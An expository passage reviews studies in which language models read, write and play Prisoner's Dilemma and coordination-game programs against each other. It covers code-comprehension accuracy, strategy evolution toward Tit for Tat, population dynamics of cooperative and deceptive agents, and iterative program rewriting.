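Language models can write many programs quickly, and researchers can control what each model knows about the others. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, first tested how well models understand strategic code. They collected 239 programs for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and asked models whether each program would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88 per cent of the time after the researchers removed comments and strategy names, and 84 per cent after they also replaced variable and function names with meaningless strings. Models made more mistakes with programs that act randomly.

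This is good evidence that models can follow code without relying on names, but it is far from proof. A player who relied on these judgements would be wrong about roughly one opponent in eight. Opponents could exploit a FairBot whose proof checker made such mistakes.

In the main experiment, two agents running the model Kimi K2 played each other over ten stages. At each stage, each agent described a strategy in words and then wrote a Python function to carry it out. The two functions played ten rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma, and each could read the other's current code. Before the next stage, each agent saw the code its opponent had just used. Some agents were told only to maximise their score, some to do so as cooperatively as possible, and some to deceive their opponent when this would help.

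The functions used their opponent's code most in the first stage and much less afterwards. They also became simpler, as the agents settled on variants of Tit for Tat, a strategy that starts by cooperating and then copies the opponent's previous move. The agents still responded to each other when they rewrote their functions. Across this game and a second one, GPT-4o, acting as a judge, classified only 9.9 per cent of the later strategies as unrelated to the opponent's previous program.

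Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner report no program that searched for proofs, but their design made such programs unlikely. The instructions didn't allow imports, so an agent would have had to fit a proof checker into a single function. A proof checker was also less necessary, because a program in a repeated game can respond to its opponent's past moves, whereas in a single round it can use only the opponent's code.

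The selection problem appeared here too. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner used the average payoffs to simulate a population of agents with the three kinds of instructions. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the population could settle as all cooperative or all deceptive, depending on where it started. In the second game, where players collect coins on a grid, agents that simply maximised their score took over from every starting point.

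A smaller experiment came closer to testing whether programs can cooperate when nobody has coordinated their text. Two agents running DeepSeek-V3 each wrote a program without seeing the other's, and the programs played 20 rounds against each other. Over ten such matches, the programs cooperated in 342 of 400 moves (85.5 per cent). After a round in which both had cooperated, they cooperated again in 305 of 306 cases.

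Only one defection came straight after mutual cooperation, so with at most one exception, every match that contained a defection had one in the first round. That was the only round in which the programs had just each other's code to go on.

The agents had not agreed on a text, but both used the same model and had the same instructions, which were to write programs that cooperate on the basis of similarity. The instructions also suggested how to measure similarity, recommended cooperating at first, and offered Tit for Tat as a fallback. The experiment shows that two separately written programs can cooperate without being identical when their authors have the same training and instructions. It can't show how much reading each other's code contributed, because there was no comparison group whose programs couldn't do so. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner acknowledge that discussions of such strategies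 in the training data may have influenced the programs in their study.

Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving*, used o4-mini to write programs for two players in turn. At each turn, the model reads one player's current program and rewrites the other's, using error messages and scores to improve it. The finished programs don't read each other, and the method involves no proofs. It avoids the regress of mutual prediction because the model always responds to a program that is fixed during that turn.

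Lin and colleagues tested the method on three small games in which both players always receive the same payoff. In one, the best outcome gives each player 11, but both lose 30 if one player aims for it and the other chooses the second option. The programs reached the best outcome in all three games after at most one revision. Results were much less stable in a harder game where two players gather food on a grid.

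The players in all these games want the same thing, so they lack the main reason to disagree about procedures. Lin and colleagues also fix the order of turns, and at the end their algorithm keeps the pair of programs with the highest total payoff. This rule is procedure P in the game of the two companies, so the second company's reason to reject P would also be a reason to reject the algorithm.
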